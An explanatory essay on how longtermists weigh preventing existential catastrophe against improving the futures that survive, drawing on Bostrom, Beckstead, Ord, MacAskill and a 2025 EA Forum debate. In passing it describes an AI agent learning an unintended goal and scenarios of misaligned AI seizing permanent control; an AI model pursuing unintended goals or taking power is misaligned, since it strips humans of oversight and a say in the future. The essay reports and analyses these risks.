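# Surviving or flourishing: how to divide longtermist effort in the age of AI

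## The choice between surviving and flourishing

People who want the long-run future to go well can try to prevent catastrophes, such as human extinction, that would leave the future with almost no value. They can also try to improve the futures in which no such catastrophe happens. In the series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the first aim "Surviving" and the second "Flourishing". He wrote the series for Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies how AI could change society.

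Suppose a foundation can fund one more researcher. One candidate would work on preventing AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals take permanent control from humans. The other would work on which values advanced AI should have and who should control it. Both might study the same systems, but the takeover researcher tries to make sure that people still have a say in the future, while the values researcher tries to improve what happens if they do. To choose between them, the foundation needs a view of how likely a catastrophe is and how good the future would be without one.

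In the opening essay, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill puts work on Flourishing "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on Surviving, though he is not confident that it ranks higher. Even this fairly modest claim goes against current practice, because most people who try to help the far future concentrate on survival.

### The basic concepts

Both candidates appeal to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important features of what we do today. Ordinary calls for long-term thinking, such as those about climate change, cover decades or perhaps a century. Longtermists look thousands or millions of years ahead, as the editors Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) point out in *Essays on Longtermism*. A stronger version of longtermism holds that the impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions. Greaves and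 MacAskill defend it in a paper that Thornley condenses in *Summary*. The foundation's problem arises even on the weaker version.

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, illustrates the moral idea with an example. Someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child cuts a foot on it. Most people would think the littering just as bad if the child came along a hundred years later. The rest of the argument concerns scale, since a hundred million more years on Earth would hold a million generations at one per century.

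Nobody knows how such a future will go, so longtermists usually compare actions by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of a hundred lives saved.

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes extinction or permanently and drastically destroys the potential for a good future, and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. For the people alive at the time, total extinction is only about 1% worse. It is vastly worse if we also count future generations, because they would never exist. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk that updates his book on existential risk, Toby Ord also includes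 any other way humanity could permanently lose its entire potential. For example, it could be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently seized power, even if they kept some humans alive.

People worry about AI takeover because of misalignment, the tendency of an AI system to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Throughout training, going to that spot had earned the same reward as getting the coin, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's good scores which of the two it had learned.

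Lock-in occurs when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a dominant world power that trains an AI to enforce one constitution, gives it the means to do so and stores backup copies of it. That constitution could stay in force indefinitely. Its adoption would count as an existential catastrophe if life under it were close to worthless, but not if life were merely mediocre. Much of the case for hiring the values researcher rests on mediocre outcomes of this kind.

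Longtermist funders often compare problems by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little effort a problem gets) and tractability (how much progress added effort would bring). For example, 80,000 Hours thinks the scale of engineered pandemics is large because one could kill more than 90% of the population. The problem also looks neglected, since the organisation's current list of problems includes an estimate that prevention gets $1–2 billion a year, about a five-hundredth of what climate change gets. And it looks tractable, since governments could stockpile protective equipment and screen waste water for unfamiliar pathogens. A low score on one criterion can cancel out high scores on the others, so even a huge problem is a poor use of money if nobody knows what to do about it. MacAskill thinks Flourishing beats Surviving on scale and neglectedness but is probably less tractable,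 which he regards as the strongest argument against his position.

### The narrow-target premise

If almost every future without a catastrophe would be about as good as possible, the values researcher has little left to improve. The dispute exists because some people think few of those futures would be that good. On their view, a world could avoid catastrophe, and even be a pleasant place to live, but still achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have had.

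Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill set out this premise in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They compare reaching a great future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew is more likely to land if the island is large and close, if it navigates well, or if it can send out several boats. The narrow-target premise is only that the island is small and far away. A crew could still reach it by navigating well, so the premise does not settle how well the future will go.

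"A small fraction" refers to a scale on which extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of one's probability distribution over the value of the future, so there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a better one. Gambles define the values in between. A future is worth a tenth of the best one if it is exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. A future is worth less than half of the best one if a coin flip between the best future and extinction would be better than that future.

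This makes the premise more demanding than it first sounds, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it does not seem intuitively obvious to them. By their definition a "eutopia" has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future. If they are right, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Anyone who turns that gamble down because the certain future has more long-run value is rating it at more than half of the best. (Someone might also turn it down because extinction would kill everyone now alive. That is a good reason, but a different one, since the scale measures only the long-run future.)

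Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate a possible near miss with a "common-sense utopia", a future that most people today would call a success. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise where animals suffer very little.

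This civilisation could still miss most of what was possible. It stays within our solar system, while Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect. If value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing lives, a hundred billion people would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. Many people reject that assumption, and for them the example has little force. But the civilisation could also have flaws unrelated to its size. Society might own digital minds as it now owns software, and even if those minds did not suffer, they might be far worse off than they could have been. Or people might have settled on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. The inhabitants might not notice such flaws, because everyone who could complain would be content.

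In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill describes medieval European stories about Cockaigne, a land where nobody grew old and everyone could eat as much as they liked. Medieval peasants would probably regard today's rich countries as Cockaigne, yet these countries are far from perfect. Our own picture of utopia may be just as limited.

Others think that most futures in which humanity survives would be very good, for instance because a great future needs little more than material abundance and individual freedom. 80,000 Hours writes that problems like poverty and disease have a good chance of eventually being solved as long as civilisation continues. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute about *The Precipice*, Ord says he is really optimistic about the future we could have if we survive.

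The expected value of the future is roughly the chance of surviving multiplied by the expected value of the future given survival (MacAskill and Trammell, *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, Forethought, 2025). Each funder has to estimate both numbers. A funder who thinks surviving futures would reach 90% of the value of the best future will divide effort between survival and flourishing very differently from one who thinks they would reach 5%.

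### Why advanced AI makes the choice pressing

The choice between surviving and flourishing has become urgent because AI may soon affect both at once.

On most longtermist accounts, AI is the main source of near-term existential risk. 80,000 Hours ranks misaligned AI systems that seek power as the world's most pressing problem. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

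AI could also lock in values and power permanently. Past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that reliably kept to their goals. MacAskill argues that advanced AI may remove each of these limits, so that whoever holds power when it arrives could shape everything afterwards. This worry is now part of mainstream longtermist advice. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, near the top of its list, according to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). Lower down, the current list includes the moral status of digital minds and early decisions about who governs space, both of which MacAskill names as work on Flourishing.

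There could be little time for such decisions. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from Forethought that AI could bring a hundred years of technological progress in under ten. If so, researchers working on AI takeover and those working on values have the same few years to be useful.

AI also makes their jobs overlap. Extinction by asteroid would leave no civilisation on Earth, at least for a very long time, but an AI takeover probably would leave one, because the AI systems would go on building. MacAskill points out that anyone who works to prevent takeover for the sake of the long run has therefore already judged that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. The values researcher has to make the same sort of judgement about the quality of a future. Most people will find it much easier to rank humans above misaligned machines than to rank one human-led future above another, and they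 may be right. But a funder cannot consistently accept the judgement about machines and reject all comparisons between civilisations as guesswork.

### What the flourishing view does not assume

The view does not require consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. MacAskill does not claim that people must always produce the most good, whatever the means or the personal cost. He accepts that people have special obligations to those alive today, which he notes generally favour Surviving. A donor could therefore agree with everything he says about the far future and still hire the takeover researcher for her own children's sake. The view does need some notion of better and worse outcomes, but MacAskill suspects that any plausible moral theory has one, if only to explain why it would be worse for a trillion people to be tortured than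 for a billion to be mildly unhappy.

It also doesn't require moral realism, the view that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. MacAskill often writes of the "correct" moral view, but an anti-realist can read this as the preferences she would have after ideal reflection, and worry just as much that the future will not match them.

Finally, it comes with no blueprint for utopia. Some utopian movements of the twentieth century did terrible harm, and MacAskill takes this as a warning against any plan that rests on a narrow picture of the ideal society. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and he would rather aim for "viatopia", his word for a society that can guide itself to near-best outcomes. We can be sure that most futures will miss the target without knowing what it is, just as I can be confident that a random guess at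 a stranger's phone number is wrong without knowing the number. But this analogy helps only if good futures are as rare as correct phone numbers, so it relies on the narrow-target premise.

The view does assume a decent chance of survival. MacAskill acknowledges that his argument does not hold for people who think catastrophe is very likely. For them, most of the value at stake may lie in surviving.

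### From the concepts to a decision

The foundation has more to work out before it can hire anyone. It helps to know how the debate over this choice developed between 2013 and 2026, since its terms date from those years. The foundation then has to decide what counts as surviving, because a takeover by AI systems that build something of value could be classed as survival or as a failure to survive. After that, it can compare how much value is at stake in each aim, and adjust the result for the kind of world that would follow if a catastrophe were prevented. The results bear on an older rule of thumb, that longtermists should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe and leave the rest to later generations.

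High stakes matter little if improvements would fade over the centuries or if nobody knows how to bring them about. So the foundation has to ask whether an improvement would last, what people can do now, and how many are already doing it. It also has to work out which projects serve both aims and which help one at the expense of the other, and to consider the complaint that work on Flourishing is premature or too unfocused to fund. Only then can it decide where to put its next unit of money or work, and how confident to be in the comparison.

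## How the choice came to be posed, 2013 to 2026

The foundation's choice grew out of an older argument about speed. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) concluded that for anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, safety matters far more than faster technological progress. He calculated that even on cautious assumptions, every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, which seems to make speed the priority. But galaxies last for billions of years and we could change the date of settlement only by years or decades, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

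Bostrom later condensed this into a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. But the 2003 argument compares only safety with speed. It leaves open whether a third kind of work could do as much for the far future as preventing catastrophe. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that one might.

### Beckstead's trajectory changes

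Beckstead seems to have started out closer to Bostrom. An undated outline of his doctoral thesis, titled *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, has a chapter called "The Case for Focusing on Existential Risk". In the finished thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the corresponding chapter is "The Case for Shaping the Far Future". Beckstead holds in the thesis that what matters most is the course our descendants take over the next millions, billions or even trillions of years. Extinction is only one of the things that could change that course.

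He calls this course the world's development trajectory, and pictures it as a set of graphs of things like wealth, technology and happiness over time. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child benefits directly and may also grow up to be more productive, so that the country's economy develops very slightly sooner. This second effect speeds up development, moving the world faster along the same lines. A trajectory change alters the lines themselves. Preventing extinction would be an extreme example, and saving a species of dolphin that people love would be a very small one.

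To tell the two apart, we have to ask what would have happened otherwise. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have invented it later, so he mostly made electric light arrive sooner. Beckstead thinks the US Constitution is different, because the men who wrote it could easily have produced another document, and the one they produced is now hard to amend.

His case for small trajectory changes starts with how long humanity might last. He gives it at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it gets that far, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Its expected future is then at least 10 billion years (1% × 1% × 100 trillion). Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million therefore adds at least 10,000 expected years, whereas progress could probably be sped up by a few decades at most. Up to this point he agrees with Bostrom, but the same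 calculation applies to anything that makes the whole future better by some fraction. If we taught the next generation slightly better values and the effect lasted, the future might be a millionth better, which is worth roughly as much as removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Preventing a catastrophe would be the bigger success, but changing values might be much easier.

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) challenged the view that Bostrom had already settled the matter. He accepted that the far future is astronomically important and that we should therefore maximise humanity's long-term potential. But he rejected the next step, that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk. He argued that it depends on how they affect humanity's long-term trajectory, which includes existential risk.

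Beckstead thinks our descendants can usually fix the problems we leave them. They won't if their values have changed so much that they no longer see a problem, or if a bad standard has become so entrenched that it isn't worth replacing. His everyday example of such a standard is the QWERTY keyboard, which we still use because it suited early typewriters and many people learned it, although he is interested in effects that last far longer.

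He was much less definite about what to do. Nobody could have predicted the lasting influence of Jesus's life, and he expected most trajectory changes to be equally hard to foresee. He therefore leaned towards broad work, such as improving education, science and politics. This is the weakest part of his case because, as he admitted, it relies on guesses about how ordinary good works affect the very distant future. He also granted that preventing catastrophe has an advantage, since it helps even if we know very little about the far future.

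Beckstead e-mailed his argument to Bostrom before posting it, and published Bostrom's reply under the post. Bostrom objected that we can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, but we learn nothing from the weakest version, "do what is best". He also pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, including permanent lock-in to a radically suboptimal state. He wrote that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If they are spread out between the extremes, we need a more complicated calculation. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is all or nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time.

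Bostrom also conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them. He suggested that people could agree to aim for a civilisation they could trust to handle moral uncertainty well, which is close to what MacAskill now calls viatopia.

Beckstead agreed that a key question is whether surviving civilisations end up close to the best possible outcome. Unless we are highly confident that they do, he wrote, the astronomical waste argument alone can't show that preventing catastrophe comes first. He is right, but this only means that the case for hiring the takeover researcher needs another premise. It gives no reason to think the values researcher would achieve more.

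### Values, lock-in and *What We Owe the Future*

Beckstead's ideas soon became part of the standard case for longtermism. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill credit him with arguing from broader assumptions than Bostrom's. Beckstead had added in a follow-up that astronomical waste may involve a lower quality of life rather than a smaller population, which is close to what MacAskill means by a failure of Flourishing.

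Others had a more definite proposal than better education. They wanted to widen the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account. The Sentience Institute, a research group, studies how the circle widens, and Jacy Reese Anthis and Eze Paez defended widening it in 2021 as a way to influence the far future. The worry is that if a future society contains vast numbers of digital minds and treats them as we treat farmed animals, most of its inhabitants could have bad lives even if the society never comes near extinction.

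Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put survival first again. Ord wanted humanity to reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, and then to begin a "long reflection" on what sort of future would be best. If humanity can follow that order, most work on values can wait. But the book also discusses the lock-in of values, and if that happened before the reflection, work postponed until then would come too late.

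MacAskill gave both aims a place in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). As Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, explains, MacAskill assesses the long-term value of an outcome by multiplying three things:

- **significance**, the average value of the outcome while it lasts;
- **persistence**, how long it lasts;
- **contingency**, whether it would have happened anyway, and if so how much later.

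Because he multiplies them, one very low score can make the result low. Electric light is significant and may last as long as we do, but Edison's contribution scores low on contingency because someone else would soon have invented it.

MacAskill's longest example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant doubts this, because campaigners for other rights, such as those of women and animals, seem to have reached similar ideas around the same time. He generously supposes that the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early. That would be a magnificent achievement, but if abolition then lasted a million years, they would be responsible for only 0.03% of that time. Plant thinks no historical example in the book convincingly passes all three tests.

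MacAskill answers that our time may be unusual. He suggests that civilisation is malleable now but will soon become hard to change, partly because of advanced AI. Plant thinks this sounds like special pleading, since people tend to think their own time is special, and he notes that MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at a pivotal moment. Plant's doubts are a good reason not to rest the case on history, but they have less force against the claim that AI will make new kinds of lock-in possible, because that claim is about technology.

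Other longtermists thought the book played down AI takeover. MacAskill put the chance of a takeover this century at around 3% in an endnote. A forecaster who criticised the book in 2022 put it at about 35%, and a group of forecasters gave a combined estimate of 25% by 2100. The critic also objected to MacAskill's suggestion that a takeover would decide which civilisation continues, not whether one does, arguing that the AI civilisation was at least 95% likely to be bad. Someone who accepts the critic's figures has a much stronger reason to hire the takeover researcher than someone who accepts MacAskill's.

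### Ord's four kinds of change

Beckstead could compare a trajectory change with a reduction in risk only by saying that each might make the future better by some fraction. Ord supplied a way to measure one against the other in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter he put online in 2023 for *Essays on Longtermism*. He replaces Beckstead's many graphs with a single curve, whose height at each moment is the value humanity is producing at that moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, so the value of any change is the area it adds. Ord works out how much area we would add by shifting or stretching the curve in four simple ways.

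| Change | What happens to the curve | Value added if humanity's end date stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | It shifts to the left, so every level arrives earlier | (final height − present height) × years gained |
| Speed-up | It shrinks horizontally by some percentage | (final height − average height) × total time saved |
| Gain | It shifts upwards by a fixed amount | Increase in height × duration of the future |
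| Enhancement | It stretches upwards by some percentage | Percentage increase × average height × duration of the future |

Suppose we bring all progress forward by one year. Humanity skips a year at today's level and, if the date of its end stays fixed, gets an extra year at the final level. The benefit is the difference between those two years, however long the future is. The date would stay fixed if, say, the sun ended humanity. But if a dangerous technology ended it, and faster progress brought that technology forward by a year too, we would lose a year at today's level and gain nothing.

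A speed-up is a lasting change of pace, such as doing in 100 years what would have taken 101. If the future is good on balance, a speed-up also loses value when it brings humanity's end forward. An apparent speed-up may be only an advancement. For example, people in at least five parts of the world invented agriculture independently, so the first to do so probably just made it happen sooner.

A gain adds the same amount of value at every later time. Saving a species or a work of art could count as a gain, if its value depends only on how long it lasts. An enhancement makes every later moment better by the same percentage. Ord's most promising candidates for enhancements are improvements to humanity's values shortly before those values become locked in. The value of a gain depends only on how long the future is, while the value of an enhancement also depends on how good the future is.

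Reducing existential risk multiplies the expected value of the future, as an enhancement does. For example, raising the chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 81% multiplies that value by 81/80, or 1.0125. An enhancement that made every future moment 1.25% better would have the same effect. The foundation can therefore compare its two candidates in percentages without knowing how long the future will be.

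The comparison is fair only if nobody would make the same improvement later. Ord thinks this is a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements, because later generations will often make them without our help. Preventing an existential catastrophe meets the condition more easily, since such a catastrophe is irreversible by definition. So the equal formulas don't make the two researchers equally good choices. The values researcher must also show that the improvement won't happen anyway, which is MacAskill's test of contingency.

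Advancements do much worse. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, most of them at a high and steady level, then bringing progress forward by a year is worth about as much as improving our chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable. In a follow-up, *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), he adds that we know too little about whether progress also hastens the end of humanity to say whether advancing it is good at all. He would rather advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which would change where we are going instead of how soon we get there.

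All this assumes that we can assign value to particular times and add it up. Ord accepts that his method doesn't work for some theories of value, for example one on which extra people matter less the more people have ever lived. A funder who holds such a theory can't use the areas to choose between candidates.

### The debate week of March 2025

By 2025 the options were fairly clear, but Beckstead's side still lacked a list of things to do. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offered one that March. Its proposals are much more specific than better education, and they have a deadline. It recommends building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before AI progress accelerates sharply, and removing bureaucratic obstacles to their use in government. It also calls for early work on the rights of digital beings and on property in space.

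The following week, the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, asked its users to vote on almost exactly the problem the foundation faces. *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) ran from 17 to 23 March. Users voted on a scale to show whether they thought "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" or on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The statement applied "on the margin", and Toby Tremlett (2025) explained in *Announcing* that voters should think of the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two.

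Tremlett, who organised the week, had noticed that people on the Forum talked less about longtermism than they used to. He feared that if they talked only about extinction, they would overlook projects that aim for a better future. Users voted by placing their pictures on a front-page banner, along a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and explained their votes. MacAskill and other guests also held a written symposium, which drew 154 comments. For the sake of the debate, Tremlett treated the two aims as mutually exclusive, so improving the future by preventing extinction counted only as preventing extinction. Otherwise, people who thought preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future would have had to vote neutral.

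The voters' comments collected in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) range across the whole scale. Many of those who favoured preventing extinction did so because they saw no good way to improve surviving futures. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett was also uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, because visions of the future that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. Another user, Kenneth Diao, replied that this reasoning is self-defeating, because if we expect the future to turn out badly by our standards, we have less reason to preserve it.

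On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that plenty of people already have reason to worry about extinction, while few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. A reader objected that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity somewhere better. Shiller answered that most of them assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for a time when human-level AI is commonplace. Some voters were more pessimistic. Charlie Harrison warned that the future could be very bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock. John Salter thought that on our current course the far future was likely to be worse than nothing, in which case preventing extinction would do harm, while David Mathers wrote that he had no idea.

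Owen Cotton-Barratt also favored better futures, but he thought AI risk deserved the most attention. The statement defined "our" extinction as that of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so AI systems that replaced us could count as survivors. He therefore classed most work on AI risk as improving the futures in which "we" survive. Another voter, William Kiely, disliked this definition so much that he ignored it. Someone could therefore vote against the statement and still favor hiring the takeover researcher. This makes the voters' positions on the line a poor guide to what the foundation should do, and their reasons are more useful.

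### From *Better Futures* to the highlight week

In August 2025, MacAskill's *Better Futures* series added the narrow-target premise and a common scale on which a funder could score both aims. Most voters in March had given reasons but no numbers.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi return to Bostrom's reply to Beckstead. They turn Bostrom's remark about very good and very bad futures into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy, and reject both it and Maxipok. They also split an action's value into two parts, one from changing the probability of existential catastrophe and the other from changing how good the future is without one. The same project can therefore count toward both, which the rules of the debate week did not allow.

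The Forum devoted a week to the *Better Futures* series in April 2026, and Moorhouse answered readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. One reader asked why the series assumed that the future would be good on balance. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out futures worse than extinction to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider such futures negligible or very unlikely. He also described a disagreement among people who all want to avoid an AI catastrophe. Some want a future with recognisably human values, while others think a great future would have to be radically different, perhaps with quite different beings in charge. The values researcher would have to take a view on this, or at least look for a compromise.

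Another reader questioned the image of sailing to a small island. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse are themselves fairly pessimistic about reaching it, the reader asked, why not concentrate on improving the ship and let society drift towards better parts of the sea? This is a fair challenge to anyone with a particular utopia in mind, but less of a problem for MacAskill, because viatopia is itself a kind of well-built ship.

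A third reader wanted to pause AI development immediately, partly to allow more time for moral and philosophical questions. One respondent tentatively favoured an international pause in about two years over one now, because AI could by then help with those questions and the pause might do ten times as much good. The respondent still supported efforts to make a pause possible.

Moorhouse also said that his views on what Forethought should work on rarely depend on longtermism, since most of Forethought's topics could matter enormously within our lifetimes. If he is right, people who doubt that our actions could have effects lasting millions of years may still have a reason to fund the values researcher. But they would need a different argument from Beckstead's, which depends on the length of the future.

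## Deciding what counts as surviving

Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 10% chance that all intelligent life on Earth dies out, and a 50% chance of an AI takeover that leads to a future worth 5% of the best feasible one. In the remaining 40% of cases, humans stay in charge and reach a future worth 80% of the best. The expected value of the future is then 34.5% of the best feasible one (50% × 5% + 40% × 80%).

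If a takeover counts as a failure to survive, survival looks like the bigger problem. Preventing every such failure would leave only the human-led futures and raise the expected value to 80%, a gain of 45.5 points, while making all the human-led futures perfect would add 8. But if a takeover counts as surviving badly, extinction is the only failure to survive. Preventing it would add about 4 points, and perfecting every surviving future would add about 55. The foundation has the same beliefs about the world in both calculations, so the definition alone determines which problem looks bigger.

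### Definitions based on extinction

The simplest rule is that we survive unless we go extinct, but "we" could mean humans or something broader. MacAskill separated the two meanings in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025). Human extinction means that nobody in the human lineage remains, and that lineage includes species descended from us and people whose minds run on computers. Total extinction means that no intelligent life that originated on Earth remains. An AI takeover could kill every human without causing total extinction, because the AI systems would still exist. A pandemic could do the same if another species later evolved high intelligence and built a civilisation.

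In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) refines the idea of total extinction in two ways. She counts only premature extinction as a catastrophe, because Earth's intelligent life will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down. She also requires the surviving life to be sentient, meaning able to have experiences. If machines without feelings replaced us, intelligence would continue, but there might be nobody to experience the result.

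Longtermists also fear catastrophes that don't cause extinction. A nuclear war, for example, might leave a few survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the catastrophe was the eruption, even though humanity had already lost most of its future when the regime took over.

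### Definitions based on lost value

Bostrom's definition does cover the regime, because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of our potential as well as extinction. In 2002 he had written only of curtailing that potential, according to the Alignment Forum's *existential risk* page. His later wording specifies potential "for desirable future development", which makes it clearer that a rich and powerful civilisation could still be a catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four classes of existential risk:

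- **human extinction**, before humanity reaches technological maturity, which is close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve;
- **permanent stagnation**, in which humanity survives but never gets that far;
- **flawed realisation**, in which it does get that far, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed";
- **subsequent ruination**, in which a mature civilisation starts well and later loses its prospects for good.

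Flawed realisation matters most for the foundation's choice. By "dismally" Bostrom means that the civilisation achieves only a small part of its potential value, and by "irremediably" that nobody can feasibly put this right. His examples are a future in which machines without consciousness replace us and one with vast numbers of minds that are far less happy than they could have been. The second sounds very like what MacAskill would call a failure of Flourishing.

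Cotton-Barratt and Ord think Bostrom's definition has a problem if people have a slight chance of escaping from the totalitarian regime. We would want to avoid such a regime for the same reasons as any existential catastrophe, but if we call it one and people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent. They suggest defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The regime's takeover is then a catastrophe at once, even if people later escape. Losing the last hope of escape would be a second catastrophe.

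An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which the future has much more expected value than before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was probably one, and they call the chance of such an event "existential hope". The term doesn't separate the values researcher's work from reducing existential risk, because, as Greaves shows, hope and risk are often the same thing seen from opposite directions. If it is uncertain whether humanity will settle on good values, and a great deal depends on it, then success would be a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe. Anyone who makes success more likely therefore increases existential hope and reduces existential risk at once.

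Greaves also asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys hardly any potential, because a wonderful future remains possible. If it means how well things would go with humanity always acting for the best, the definition leaves out many of the dangers, such as a lasting dictatorship, because they involve humanity failing to act that way. She concludes that potential makes most sense as another name for expected value.

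Her own preferred definition is therefore close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. She compares the expected value an event destroys with the amount that immediate, painless extinction would destroy:

(value before − value after the event) ÷ (value before − value after extinction)

The event is an existential catastrophe if this fraction is large. Greaves suggests that "large" might mean more than 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

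The loss must also be permanent. She adds this condition because of a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. This could destroy as much value as extinction, but people who worry about existential risk don't have a brief disaster in mind.

The event must also cause the loss, not just reveal it. AI might make a dictatorship permanent when only the regime's inner circle knows this and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. The public's expectations would collapse when it found out, but the catastrophe would have happened earlier, when the regime took over. For the same reason, an alarming discovery about AI could halve the foundation's estimate of the future's value without being a catastrophe.

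### The 0.1-point threshold

In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell multiply the chance of surviving by the value of the futures in which we survive. This formula works only if all other futures are worth roughly nothing, so they need a definition of surviving that makes this true. They first consider counting only futures worth exactly zero as failures to survive. But a future in which misaligned AI takes over probably wouldn't be worth exactly zero, so almost everything longtermists now do would arguably count as work on flourishing.

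They therefore use a threshold. We fail to survive if something this century essentially guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the value of the best feasible future. A future worth 0.2% counts as survival, but one worth 0.05% does not.

The threshold keeps the formula accurate, since ignoring the failed futures can change the total by at most a tenth of a point. In the opening example, ignoring takeovers worth 5% would remove 2.5 points from a total of 34.5. MacAskill and Trammell also think their threshold is a natural way to make "existential catastrophe" precise, at least as people actually use the term. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's wording, because a civilisation that permanently loses 99% of its potential value is still at ten times the threshold and so counts as surviving.

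### Five cases and one number

The table shows how five cases come out under each definition. It assumes that each outcome is permanent unless it says otherwise.

| Case | Human extinction | Total extinction | Lost potential (Bostrom) | Lost expected value | 0.1-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic kills every human but spares other species | Failure | Survival if high intelligence evolves again | Failure | Failure unless good successors are likely | Survival if a valuable new civilisation is likely enough |
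| Takeover by AI that creates nothing of value | Failure if it kills everyone | Survival, unless life must be sentient | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Takeover by AI that creates 5% of the best value | Failure if it kills everyone | Survival | Failure | Depends on earlier expectations | Survival |
| Dictatorship under which most lives are poor | Survival | Survival | Failure if little of the possible value remains | Depends on earlier expectations | Survival unless nearly worthless |
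| Astronomical suffering | Survival | Survival | Failure | Failure | Survival |

How to classify the pandemic depends on whether some other species would eventually build a civilisation. MacAskill and Trammell think this is more likely than not. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubted it, because evolution may rarely produce a culture that accumulates technology as ours does. Bostrom adds that a new civilisation would be less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. He avoids the problem by counting every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would treat as fairly benign.

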